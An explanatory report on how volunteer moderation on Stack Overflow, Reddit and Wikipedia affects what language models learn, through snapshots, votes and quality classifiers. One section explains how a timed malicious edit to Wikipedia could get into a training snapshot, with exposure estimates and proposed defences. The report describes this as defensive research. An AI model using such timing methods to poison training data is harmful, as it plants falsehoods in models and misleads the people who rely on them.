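# How unpaid community moderation shapes the quality of AI training data

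## Who curates online text, and how language models use it

Volunteer curation is the unpaid work of deleting, correcting and voting on posts, closing questions, accepting answers and enforcing rules on a website. Many large forums, wikis and question-and-answer sites depend mostly on this work. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained partly on text from these sites. A volunteer who deletes a bad post to help the site's readers may therefore also change what a model learns. Researchers know a good deal about how curation affects communities but far less about how it affects models, and the size of that effect is unsettled.

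Most of the evidence comes from three sites: Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions; Reddit, a collection of forums called subreddits, each with its own topic; and Wikipedia, an encyclopedia written by its readers. All three leave most content decisions to unpaid people, but they distribute that power in very different ways.

### Who does the work on each site

Stack Overflow gives users more moderation powers as they gain reputation, a score they earn mainly when others vote for their posts. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) lists the points a user needs: 15 to flag a post, 500 to review posts by newcomers, 2,000 to edit anyone's question or answer, 3,000 to vote to close a question (which stops new answers), and 10,000 to vote to delete one. The aim was to divide moderation into "thousands of teeny-tiny slices of effort" and give them to ordinary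 users. The person who asked a question can also mark one answer as accepted.

Moderators, who are volunteers with formal powers, rank above these users. According to Stack Exchange's *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?*, each site in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, elects its moderators by popular vote, and they serve for life unless they resign or, very rarely, lose the post. On new sites, company staff may instead appoint temporary moderators. Paid staff keep some powers for themselves. For example, only the company's Community Management Team can destroy a moderator's account, according to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing its own affairs. In *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018), Stack Overflow counted more than 600 moderators, many of whom gave over ten hours a week.

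Moderators are supposed to handle exceptional cases. In 2013, Stack Overflow received over 7,000 questions and 11,000 answers a day. In a post about its election that year, Stack Overflow (2013) noted that many of the flags reaching moderators concerned duplicates, off-topic questions and very poor posts, which experienced users could deal with themselves. This division of work seems to function roughly as intended on Server Fault, a smaller sister site for system administrators. Meta Server Fault (2023) reported that during 2022 moderators closed 201 questions and the community closed 1,591, while moderators deleted 1,170 posts and the community deleted 9,117. But moderators handled more of the flags on answers, 2,275 compared with the community's 739. The community figures include actions by automated systems, so the share handled by ordinary users is smaller than it appears.

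Voters on Reddit have much less power. They move posts and comments up or down the page, but, as *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) points out, votes do not directly remove anything. Each subreddit's moderators do that, along with the bots they set up, above all AutoModerator, a tool for repetitive tasks that is available across the site. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing to the state of California, the company's paid employees, whom Reddit calls administrators, enforce one policy for the whole site, while moderators write and enforce the rules of their own communities.

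Redditors typically do not elect their moderators. A senior moderator adds or removes the others, and most communities have no formal check on any of them. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, asked whether members can still bring about change by complaining or leaving. They followed 316 subreddits that had been through a public conflict involving moderators, comparing records taken about five weeks apart. The moderator team changed in 31% of these periods and the rules in 10%. Changes were more common when users complained more about moderators, but departures of active users had little or no consistent association with change. The complaints and changes fall within the same period, so the study cannot show which came first, and a new moderator may well provoke complaints. Still, the moderators who decide what stays up on these subreddits changed often,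 even when the written rules did not.

Bots do much of the moderation on Reddit. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million approvals and removals in the logs of 24 subreddits, up to November 2022, and found that humans made 55.9% of them and bots 44.1%. In about one case in seven, moderators (human or automated) made contradictory decisions on the same item. When a bot acted first in such a dispute, it removed the item 95% of the time, and a human often put it back. Disputes don't show bots' general error rate, because they exclude correct removals that nobody questioned. The sample is also unusual because it contains only subreddits that chose to publish their logs, mostly political and controversial ones. The researchers identified bots by their usernames.

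Reddit also uses its own automation. By July 2026, its updated AI systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*). A month later, the company gave more moderators access to Rules Hub, an AI-based tool (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*). The state of a subreddit's text therefore depends on automation as well as volunteers, and increasingly so.

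On Wikipedia, the contributor and the curator are often the same person. Editors who object to a sentence rewrite it or restore the earlier version, rather than voting on it, and argue on the article's discussion page if someone else objects. Most language editions let people edit without an account, although the Portuguese edition requires one (Johnson and Lescak, 2022, *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*). Common policies require editors to write from a neutral point of view, make claims that readers can verify, and leave out original research. Editors choose some volunteers to be administrators, who can also delete pages and block accounts. Reddit uses the same word for its employees. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, where Johnson and Lescak work, pays staff to run the servers and software and leaves the articles almost entirely to the editors.

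English Wikipedia also has many automated tools. A filter blocks many bad edits before they appear, a bot named ClueBot NG reverts vandalism, and machine-learning models flag suspicious edits for people to check. Smaller editions generally lack such tools. Wikipedia had more than 300 editions in 2022, so "Wikipedia" in a list of training data can refer to text that volunteers have curated heavily or hardly at all.

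### Four routes into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A developer runs trillions of words through the model, which learns to predict what comes next by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers get community text as snapshots, copies of a site at one moment, either from a web crawl or from a data dump that the site publishes.

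Johnson and Lescak wrote in 2022 that many large language models, perhaps all, had made extensive use of Wikipedia. It provided more than half of the training text for BERT, an influential Google model from 2018. They also reported that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models included every article, whatever its quality. Volunteer editors grade articles and label the best ones "featured", but these grades did not affect which articles were included, so volunteers influenced such datasets through their edits rather than their grades.

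Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Developers use it to strengthen particular abilities, such as programming or mathematics. A good page can influence the model more here than in pretraining, because it makes up a larger share of the text and the developer may repeat it.

Training on preferences comes later and requires pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. A developer can use many of these preference pairs to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then use the scores to train the language model itself. Hired raters usually mark the better answer, but a site where users vote on answers already holds millions of comparisons, so the votes themselves can become training data.

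Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks a question. The system searches the web or a stored collection and copies relevant passages into the model's input before the model answers. The weights do not change, and the text can be as recent as the search index.

The same page can give a model different information depending on when it is copied and how it is used. In a hypothetical example, someone asks on Stack Overflow why a program stopped working after a software update. One reply is an advertisement, which users flag and delete within the hour. The other two are a neat fix, which gets forty votes, and a clumsy one, which gets two. Six months later another update breaks the neat fix, and an editor corrects it. A snapshot taken before the deletion contains the advertisement. A snapshot from the first month contains both fixes, and a model that trains on it in pretraining or mid-training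 learns advice that will soon be wrong. A preference pair built from the votes still favours the original neat fix after it stops working. Only a system that retrieves the page after the correction gets the updated fix.

### Quality and reliability

"Quality" has at least three meanings in discussions of training data, and writers shift between them. It can mean that the text is accurate, so that its statements are true and its code runs. It can mean that a model trained on the text scores higher on benchmarks. Or it can mean that the text is free of abuse and spam.

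Text can easily have one of these qualities without another. An answer that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is dangerous even if it is courteous and free of spam, and a rude answer may be correct. Johnson and Lescak give an example from Wikipedia, where bots once wrote large numbers of articles about towns by inserting populations and locations from databases into standard sentences. English Wikipedia had 36,000 of these articles by an early count. The articles may be accurate, and few people would consider them spam, but Johnson and Lescak suggest that developers might remove the near-duplicates or give them less weight, because a model has little to learn from the same sentence thousands of times.

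Volunteers also work on different kinds of quality. A moderator who removes insults makes a forum cleaner, but not necessarily more accurate. Votes on technical answers are a closer measure of accuracy, but they record what readers liked, and *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that ranking by popularity may reinforce dominant views and bury minority ones. Hardly anyone edits an article to raise a model's benchmark scores, so an experiment that uses those scores to show that a filter improved "data quality" has not shown that the text became more accurate.

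Here, a model's reliability covers whether its answers are correct, whether they are up to date, and whether it avoids guessing when it does not know. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The fix in the example was correct when the snapshot was taken but useless half a year later. A model may also know a great deal and still invent a village's population instead of saying it does not know. Voting and editing most directly affect correctness, while keeping answers up to date requires people to keep posting and revising. Volunteers influence guessing less directly, since much depends on whether developers train the model to express doubt.

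### What is hard to find out

How much models depend on volunteers' work is a separate question from what happens to them when that work shrinks or stops. A model might have learned much of its programming skill from fifteen years of Stack Overflow, yet lose little if the site closed tomorrow, because snapshots would still contain the old answers. The loss would appear later, when users asked about software that nobody had discussed in public.

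In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report, Reddit warns investors that any moderator can quit at any time and that moderators can act together to shut down their communities. Pang and colleagues describe a slower danger, in which people take their questions to AI systems instead of the communities, the communities produce less, and later models have less fresh text to learn from. This loop is plausible, but their evidence, a survey of 217 people and 11 interviews, concerns how people use these sites and what they expect of them, and does not test whether any model has become worse.

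Outsiders can rarely test this on the leading models, chiefly because developers seldom disclose what they trained on. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque, according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the fall may be because the scorers made several indicators stricter and added companies they had not scored before, but the low level matters more here than the trend. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* called the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training data and noted that Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

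To measure Reddit's effect on a model, an outsider would need to know not only that the developer used Reddit, but also which snapshot it took, which posts the filters dropped, and how often the rest appeared in training. Researchers therefore tend to use open datasets and train their own, usually much smaller, models. The standard method is an ablation, in which researchers remove or change one part of the training data, retrain the model and measure the difference. Each run costs money, and a result from a small model may not hold for one trained on a hundred times more text.

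Copies also make it hard to measure how much a site contributes to a model. Wikipedia is part of The Pile, an open training set, but its text also appears in Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages. A researcher who removes the official Wikipedia dump from a training mix therefore leaves some of Wikipedia's text behind, and may conclude that Wikipedia contributed little. The effect of volunteer moderation is even harder to measure. Leaving out Stack Overflow shows how much its questions, answers and moderation contribute together. Isolating the moderation would require a version of the site as it would have looked without moderators, and ordinary snapshots lack the posts that volunteers had already deleted.

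## What moderation changes before a site is copied

A snapshot's contents depend partly on how far volunteers had got in dealing with each bad post when someone copied the site. A filter may have stopped the post before anyone saw it, or the post may have stayed up for years without any reader noticing a problem. The three bad posts below are invented, but each takes a typical path through its site.

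### A wrong answer, a spam comment and a false edit

Suppose someone on Stack Overflow answers a question about dates with code that fails in leap years. Readers who notice can vote the answer down, which moves it below better ones, and leave a comment explaining the fault. The author may then correct the code, or another user may edit it. Closing the question would leave the existing answers in place. Deleting the answer would hide it from ordinary readers, but only the author, a moderator or enough experienced users voting together can do that. An answer that is merely wrong can therefore stay up indefinitely, with a low score and an ignored comment.

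Most editing happens early, and authors do most of it. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow because its size would have dominated the results. On the median site, 32% of answers posted between January 2021 and October 2022 had their text edited within 30 days. Authors edited 27% of answers in that time, and other users edited 6%. Later changes were rare. Fewer than one answer in 150 changed length between September 2023 and April 2024. The sites do not record edits made in the first five minutes, so these figures miss some quick fixes. Recorded edits can also be mere spelling fixes, so the share of answers whose substance was corrected after those five minutes must be lower than 32%.

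These sites record each edit and its date in the post's history. Outsiders can see less of a deletion, mainly a gap in the numbering of posts, and Liu used these gaps as a rough measure of how much volunteers had deleted.

Suppose someone posts a Reddit comment that links to a fake shop. AutoModerator checks it against the subreddit's rules and may remove it within seconds or hold it for a human to review. If the comment gets through, readers can downvote or report it. A moderator who sees the report can remove the comment, perhaps within a minute on a busy subreddit or the next morning on a quiet one. If people have already replied, a placeholder marks where the comment was. Reddit also records the removal in the subreddit's moderation log, but moderators usually keep that log private, so it is hard for outsiders to measure how long bad comments stay up.

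Wikipedia's records are much more open. If someone changes a politician's year of birth to a false one and the edit gets past the filters, the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG assesses it next. According to the bot's own Wikipedia page, *ClueBot NG*, it catches about 40% of vandalism when its operators allow it to misjudge at most 0.1% of good edits. It caught about 55% under an older limit of 0.25%, but the operators tightened the limit to spare more innocent editors, accepting that more vandalism would get through.

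People deal with much of the rest. The Wikimedia Foundation distinguishes fast patrolling, in which editors watch a list of recent changes or a personal list of articles, from slow patrolling, in which someone comes across the damage while reading or while checking a suspicious user's other edits. Slow patrolling generally takes days. A false year of birth will probably be caught this way, because anyone who doesn't know the subject can't tell it from the right one. Correcting the year adds a new version to the article's public history, where the false version normally remains.

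Measured revert times vary a lot depending on which edits are studied. In one Wikimedia Foundation analysis, editors and bots had reverted 247 of the 303 English Wikipedia edits classed as low quality, in a median of three minutes. The median was one to two hours on the Hindi and Marathi editions, where bots reverted none. ClueBot NG reverted only about 10% of the low-quality English edits, so people made most of the reverts even on the edition with the best tools.

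Reverts took far longer in data that the Wikimedia Foundation collected while monitoring elections in 2024. Of 142,538 edits between January and October, editors and bots reverted 13,523. A quarter of those lasted seven minutes or less, but half lasted more than an hour and a half, and a quarter lasted nearly 20 hours or more. Some of the reverted edits were probably not errors, because editors also revert changes they disagree with, particularly in articles about politics.

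### What each kind of copy captures

Stack Exchange publishes its sites as a data dump. According to Liu, the dump holds the latest version of each answer and leaves out deleted answers. The leap-year answer would appear in corrected form if somebody had edited it before the dump was made, and not at all if volunteers had deleted it by then. If they had only voted it down and commented, the dump would still contain the faulty code. A developer who extracts the answers but ignores scores and comments would get that code without either warning.

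Few answers that appear in one dump are missing from the next. Liu compared two dumps and found that, of 3.55 million answers in the September 2023 dump, 4,663 were gone by April 2024, or about one in 760. The comparison doesn't cover answers that volunteers deleted before September, and they may well delete new answers much more often than old ones. Still, it suggests that most deleted answers on these sites are removed before they ever appear in a dump.

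For most users, Wikipedia's database download page recommends a dump file with only the current revision of each article. The current revision is the one that was live when the copying process reached the page. If someone inserts a false date at 10:00 and an editor fixes it at 10:05, a copy made at 10:03 will contain the false date. Other files contain every revision of every page and expand to several terabytes. They include both the false date and the correction, and the user has to work out which is which.

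Users of the standard file get the correction in the next dump. This now takes longer because the Wikimedia Foundation, which used to publish dumps twice a month, dropped the mid-month run in January 2026, according to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Customers who need fresher text can pay the Foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, for weekly or daily copies. These may include a small number of articles that volunteers have already deleted, which disappear from later copies, according to the service's *Snapshot API* documentation.

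What a copy of Reddit contains depends heavily on how soon after posting it is made. An archive that records comments as soon as they appear will capture the link to the fake shop before a moderator has seen it, and will keep it permanently if it never revisits the comment. A crawler that visits the thread a day later finds the placeholder instead. Two datasets described as Reddit might therefore cover the same threads in the same month, although one contains what moderators left up and the other also contains much of what they took down.

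Web crawls have a similar problem on every site, because a crawler saves each page as a visitor would see it at that moment and may not return for months. It may save an error that is corrected within three minutes, but it is much more likely to save one that remains for a year.

Copies also go out of date, because volunteers' later corrections to the site don't reach them. Kamali (2025) complained in *Introducing Wikipedia Monthly* that the official Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, dated from 2023. A developer who downloaded it in July 2025 got every error present in the 2023 copy, including those that editors had since fixed. Wikimedia Enterprise has released a newer dataset, taken in May 2026, and describes it as "a photograph of Wikipedia as it stood at one point in time".

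### Why slow errors dominate a snapshot

The number of errors in a copy depends on how fast people add them and how long they last:

**errors in a snapshot = errors added per hour × mean hours each error survives**

This is a case of Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. For example, the number of customers in a shop equals the number who arrive per hour multiplied by the average number of hours they stay, as long as both figures are reasonably steady.

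Suppose people add 100 errors an hour to a site. Volunteers and bots catch 99 of them after 0.1 hours, or six minutes, and the remaining one lasts for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At any moment the site contains 99 × 0.1 = 9.9 of the quickly caught errors and 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 of the long-lasting ones. A snapshot would therefore contain about 1,010 errors, 1,000 of them long-lasting, even though only 1% of the errors people add last that long.

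If moderators took twice as long to fix the errors they now catch quickly, the snapshot would contain about 10 more errors. Doubling the time for the slow ones would add 1,000. Slower removal of obvious vandalism would therefore hardly affect a site's snapshots, but the snapshots could get much worse while the site looked as well kept as before.

The median time to revert, which researchers often report, is therefore a poor guide to what a copy contains. In the invented example the median is six minutes, but nearly every error in the snapshot lasts for weeks. Real revert times on English Wikipedia are similarly skewed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, used editors' comments on their changes to find reverts between January 2021 and June 2022. About half came within five minutes, and about 90% within a day. The fastest half therefore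 added at most two and a half minutes to the mean survival time, while the slowest tenth added at least 2.4 hours.

A study of reverts includes only edits that somebody reverted, so even these figures leave out the errors that matter most in the formula. An error that nobody ever notices appears in every later snapshot. In the Foundation's sample, 56 of the 303 low-quality edits on English Wikipedia had not been reverted. Another editor may have rewritten the text later without marking the change as a revert, or the bad text may still be there.

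Wrong answers on Stack Exchange sites probably last longer still, since readers often respond to a bad answer by writing a better one and leaving the bad one below it. Liu found that few answers change after the first months, which is consistent with this, although the finding covers all answers and not just wrong ones.

ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts edits on Wikipedia, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as a natural experiment, comparing Wikipedia with and without the bot. Edits that were eventually reverted stayed up nearly twice as long during the outages. A review in *Recent research* (2013), a section of Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, explains that the bot made the vast majority of its reverts within a minute and that no other tool did the same job while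 it was down. Fewer of the edits made during an outage were reverted at first, but people reverted more of them later, and the final proportion was about the same as usual.

If the mean survival time of these edits doubled during an outage, a copy made then would contain twice as many of them. The study's main figure is a median, however, and the mean may have changed by more or less. Volunteers later found the additional errors, so a snapshot taken well after the bot came back would contain few of them. Errors that both the bot and the patrollers missed would be in the snapshot with or without an outage.

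During the outages, patrollers who had to remove obvious vandalism by hand may have had less time to check dates and sources, so errors that take longer to find may have built up. Times to revert would be a bad way to detect this because they leave out errors that nobody has found yet. The outages also happened 15 years ago, and Wikipedia's tools have changed since. Geiger and Halfaker established that people could catch the vandalism the bot would have caught, but not as quickly.

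### Malicious edits that last just long enough

Unlike ordinary vandals, someone who wants to plant a falsehood in training data cares when the site is copied, because the edit needs to stand only at that moment. The snapshot will still contain the falsehood even if editors remove it from the site minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues estimated how exposed Wikipedia was to this by combining records of past snapshots with the revert times described above, without making any edits themselves. They found that malicious edits could have got into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. In 35 other language editions, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of those editions were more exposed than the English one.

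Nobody is likely to alter 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice. The estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its blocks on accounts and internet addresses that misbehave. It also assumes only one attempt on each article, so someone who kept trying on a few chosen articles might do better than the figure implies. Altering a small number of articles may also be enough to affect a model. In a separate experiment, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in a dataset of about 400 million, and an image model trained on the result misclassified a picture of their choice 60% of the time. The 6.5% measures how open the Wikipedia snapshot was to bad text. The effect of that text on a language model is unknown, because they did not train one on an altered copy of Wikipedia.

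They proposed two defences, both of which give volunteers more time. The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can know when a given page will be copied. They calculated that spreading the copying evenly over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles. But they assumed that every malicious edit lasts 2.5 hours, their figure for the average time editors take to detect vandalism, so the calculation overstates the protection for articles that few people watch.

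The second defence is to delay releasing the finished snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On the English edition, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A delay doesn't help with plausible false statements that nobody notices. Nor would it work for a crawl of the whole web, because most websites have no editors who check each change.

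The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before they published, and it acknowledged it. The Foundation has since changed how it makes its copies, though it gives reliability as the reason. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) describes new files built from a stored table of revisions, and its *Wikimedia Downloads* now directs users to them instead of the old XML dumps. In early 2026, however, the Foundation said it had no plan to withdraw the old system's version of the articles file, the one it recommends to most users. The 6.5% estimate applies to the process used in 2022, and the new files may be more or less exposed.

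Developers can also screen out bad edits themselves. The Foundation's paid and free article copies come with a "revert risk" score, the estimated probability that editors will undo the latest change. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that customers can use the score to decide whether to accept an edit or wait for the next version. The same data marks new articles that no experienced editor has reviewed and, on English Wikipedia, counts the places where editors have asked for a citation. A developer with the full history could also take the most recent version of each article that had stood for at least a day. This would exclude most of what volunteers catch quickly, but the text would be slightly older, and errors nobody had noticed, such as a false year of birth, would still get through.

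## How votes and links decide which web pages are used for training

Volunteers also influence which pages are taken for training from sites they have never edited or moderated. Developers have used Reddit votes, Wikipedia's citations and the text of Wikipedia itself to choose pages from the rest of the web. The people who voted and added citations were trying to help other readers, but developers used their choices to select pages that most of them had never seen.

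### From links to resemblance

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on WebText, a collection of pages from outside Reddit that users had linked to in posts with a minimum vote score. Moderators had some influence too, because a post they removed quickly would collect few votes. A home inspector's clear guide to finding damp in old houses would be left out if nobody on Reddit had linked to it.

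In 2020, OpenAI needed much more text for GPT-3 and took it from Common Crawl. To choose among the pages, it trained a quality classifier, a small program that scored each page by its resemblance to examples of good writing from WebText, Wikipedia and books. A page could now be included without a link from Reddit if its wording resembled that of pages Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI also kept some low-scoring pages at random.

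Meta filtered web pages for LLaMA (2023) with a classifier whose positive examples were pages that Wikipedia cites as references. Wikipedia editors add references to support claims, so these examples reflect judgements about evidence, whereas a vote on Reddit may only mean that the page was funny.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt several of these classifiers and applied them to pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. If scores were unrelated to occupation, keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages would keep about 10% from each occupation. The classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit instead kept 43% of the pages by game developers and 35% of those by data scientists. When the researchers used the same classifier to remove the lowest-scoring 10%, they lost 31% of the pages by home inspectors. The classifier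 trained on Wikipedia's references favoured pages by correspondents, historians and mayors, and disfavoured those by quilters.

These preferences look a lot like the interests of Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors. They have little to do with accuracy, since home inspectors presumably know their subject as well as game developers know theirs. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers usually apply several in a row, so the proportions in a finished training set may differ.

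### How a quality classifier works

In *DataComp-LM*, a project for comparing training sets under fixed conditions, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe how they built one of these classifiers. They started with pages from Common Crawl, removed spam and other obvious junk with simple rules, and then used the classifier to choose among the remaining pages.

Its positive set contained 200,000 texts. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by AI models. The other half came from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues joined each question to its highest-scoring answer. They used a thread only if the question scored at least 0, the best answer scored at least 5, and the thread had at least three comments.

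The negative set contained 200,000 web pages picked at random. Nobody had judged these pages to be bad, and many were probably good.

Li and colleagues then trained fastText, a simple and very fast program, to tell the two sets apart by their words and pairs of adjacent words. The classifier gives each page a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the page belongs to the positive set. They scored all the pages and kept the top 10%, without checking whether what the pages said was true.

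The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has about 3 billion pages from all over the web, chosen partly by using about 100,000 Reddit threads and the same number of synthetic texts.

A high score doesn't simply mean that a page looks like a typical positive example. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that a perfect classifier trained on two sets of equal size would give this score:

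**score = P ÷ (P + W)**

Here P is a kind of page's share of the positive set, and W is its share of the web. Suppose chatty explanations make up 40% of the positive set and 20% of the web, while numbered instructions make up 10% of the positive set and 1% of the web. The explanations score 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or 0.67, and the instructions score 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or 0.91. The instructions rank higher even though they are only a quarter as common in the positive set. The classifier gives high scores to whatever distinguishes the positive examples from ordinary web pages, which may not be what people were voting for.

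Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training small models on pages selected by classifiers that used different positive sets. Stricter selection generally improved the models' benchmark scores. But with several of the positive sets, selecting more strictly eventually made the models worse at predicting the positive set itself, which should not happen if the classifier were finding more text of the same kind. The researchers conclude that much of the benefit comes from removing bad pages. In one case, the positive examples were shorter than most web pages, and the classifier scored shorter pages higher.

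### Which examples of good writing work best

Li and colleagues compared four positive sets by training a model with 7 billion parameters (another name for weights) on each selection. Everything else stayed the same, including the 10% threshold. Their main measure, CORE, averages results on 22 tests of subjects such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. It first adjusts each test for guessing:

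**adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)**

In the paper's scores, a model that only guesses gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. On a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, a model that answers 56% of questions correctly scores about 41. The table also gives unadjusted results on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects.

| Positive set | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
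| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/explainlikeimfive | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No quality classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

OpenWebText2 is a public imitation of WebText, so it contains pages that Reddit users linked to. A separate comparison in the same paper, which used the same training settings, produced the last row.

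All three older positive sets gave a lower CORE score than using no classifier. The gap for the GPT-3 mix is small enough to be chance, particularly as Li and colleagues say they could not properly explore how much results vary between runs. The 3.6-point gap for OpenWebText2 is less likely to be chance. A looser threshold might have suited these sets better, but on this evidence, volunteers' approval of the examples doesn't guarantee a useful filter.

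The paper's comparisons of positive sets always use the Reddit and synthetic halves of the winning mix together, so they can't show how much Reddit's voters contributed to its success. The gain may have come from the Reddit answers, from the synthetic ones, or from something they share, such as the form of a question followed by an explanation. Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pair to be a good choice across several benchmarks, but they also treated it as one set.

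Even a test of the Reddit half alone would not show how much the votes matter. To measure that, researchers would have to train one classifier on the top-voted answers and another on random answers to the same questions, then compare the resulting models. This would take fairly little computing time. Li and colleagues estimate that training a 1.4-billion-parameter model in their setup takes 240 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, compared with 3,700 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Results at the two sizes were also closely correlated across ten ways of selecting data.

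The answer would matter beyond one dataset, because other developers have adopted this classifier. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, the Allen Institute for AI used the classifier to filter the training data of its open model OLMo 2. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as widely used. Some votes on r/explainlikeimfive therefore influence the training data of several later models, although nobody has established by how much.

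### Votes, individual ratings and links between sites

Li and colleagues also asked whether people could judge training data directly. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors marked 499 random pages as good or bad for training a language model. Three of them judged each page. Their average agreement was 71%, and all three agreed on 281 pages.

The researchers then checked whether filters that agreed more with these judgements produced better models, and found no such pattern. One filter worked by asking a language model whether each page was useful. Given a page that people had marked good and one they had marked bad, it scored the good one higher about 82% of the time. For both the best and worst fastText filters, the figure was about 73%. Yet the model trained on pages chosen by the language-model filter scored about 28.5 on CORE, while several of the fastText filters led to scores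 above 31. These models were smaller than those in the table, so the scores are not comparable.

The researchers used the ratings to assess existing filters, not to train a new one, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from human judgement. They suspect that people choosing pages by hand would pick too narrow a range, but they left that for others to test.

Votes could be more useful than such ratings. The raters had to guess what would help a language model, which is hard to tell from reading a page, while voters on r/explainlikeimfive only had to decide whether an answer was a good explanation, often with other answers to the same question beside it. Many people can vote on one answer, so a single careless vote has less effect. But a score of 5 may represent only a handful of people, and voters who can see how an answer is doing may simply follow earlier voters.

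Combining many people's judgements is not enough, however. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, rates a site by how many others link to it and how well linked those others are. Li and colleagues sorted pages into five groups by the PageRank of their sites and trained models on each group. The models scored between 26.1 and 27.3 on CORE, while one trained on a random sample from all five groups scored 27.8. One likely problem is that PageRank was applied to whole sites, so good and bad pages on the same site got the same rating. Wikipedia also combines many people's judgements, and it did badly as a positive set. The form of the examples may matter at least as much as how many people approved of them.

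### Style and substance

Many of the CORE tests are question-answering tasks, so a filter that favours questions and answers may raise the score partly by giving the model practice at the format. *Gaperon* raises a related concern that filters for educational pages may favour exam-style questions and worked solutions. Strict filtering could then increase the share of training data made up of any benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. To check for this, Li and colleagues removed text that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag and trained again. The scores did not fall, so leaked questions probably don't explain their gains on those two benchmarks.

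The choice of format can also exclude other kinds of good writing. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier in the same way as Li and colleagues and examined its most extreme scores. Many pages that scored 0% were well written, especially those resembling news articles, while many that scored 100% were noisy or meaningless. Seo and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to associate news with the negative set, because news is common on the web but rare among questions and answers. They also suspect that code and mathematics in OpenHermes had led it to give high scores to strings of symbols. They were promoting a rival filter, and extreme cases are weak evidence of how well the classifier ranks ordinary pages. Even so, such a classifier could clearly exclude an accurate news report because of how it was written.

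Ma and colleagues also found that the DataComp-LM classifier kept too little text related to code, and that models trained on its selection did worse on programming tests than models trained on a more varied selection. This is compatible with Seo and colleagues' suspicion, since a classifier could give high scores to meaningless symbols and still reject readable pages about programming. Such pages include many discussions on programming forums, so a filter built partly from one volunteer community's work may remove the work of other communities.

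### Labels written by language models

Developers can also ask a language model to grade pages instead of collecting examples of good writing. To build FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset released in 2024, developers had Meta's Llama 3 score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Having a large model read every page would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the grades and used it on the rest. Even a classifier built on a language model is expensive at this scale. According to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), one such classifier needs about 6,000 hours on an H100 chip to process 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas fastText doesn't need such chips.

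This method has not fully replaced the older one. In Li and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 38.7 on CORE, compared with 44.1 for one trained on the same amount of DCLM-Baseline. The two datasets differ in more than their classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that Reddit votes beat model-written grades. The classifiers select very different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a dataset that uses both, reports that only about 10% of the documents rated high quality by at least one classifier were rated high quality by both.

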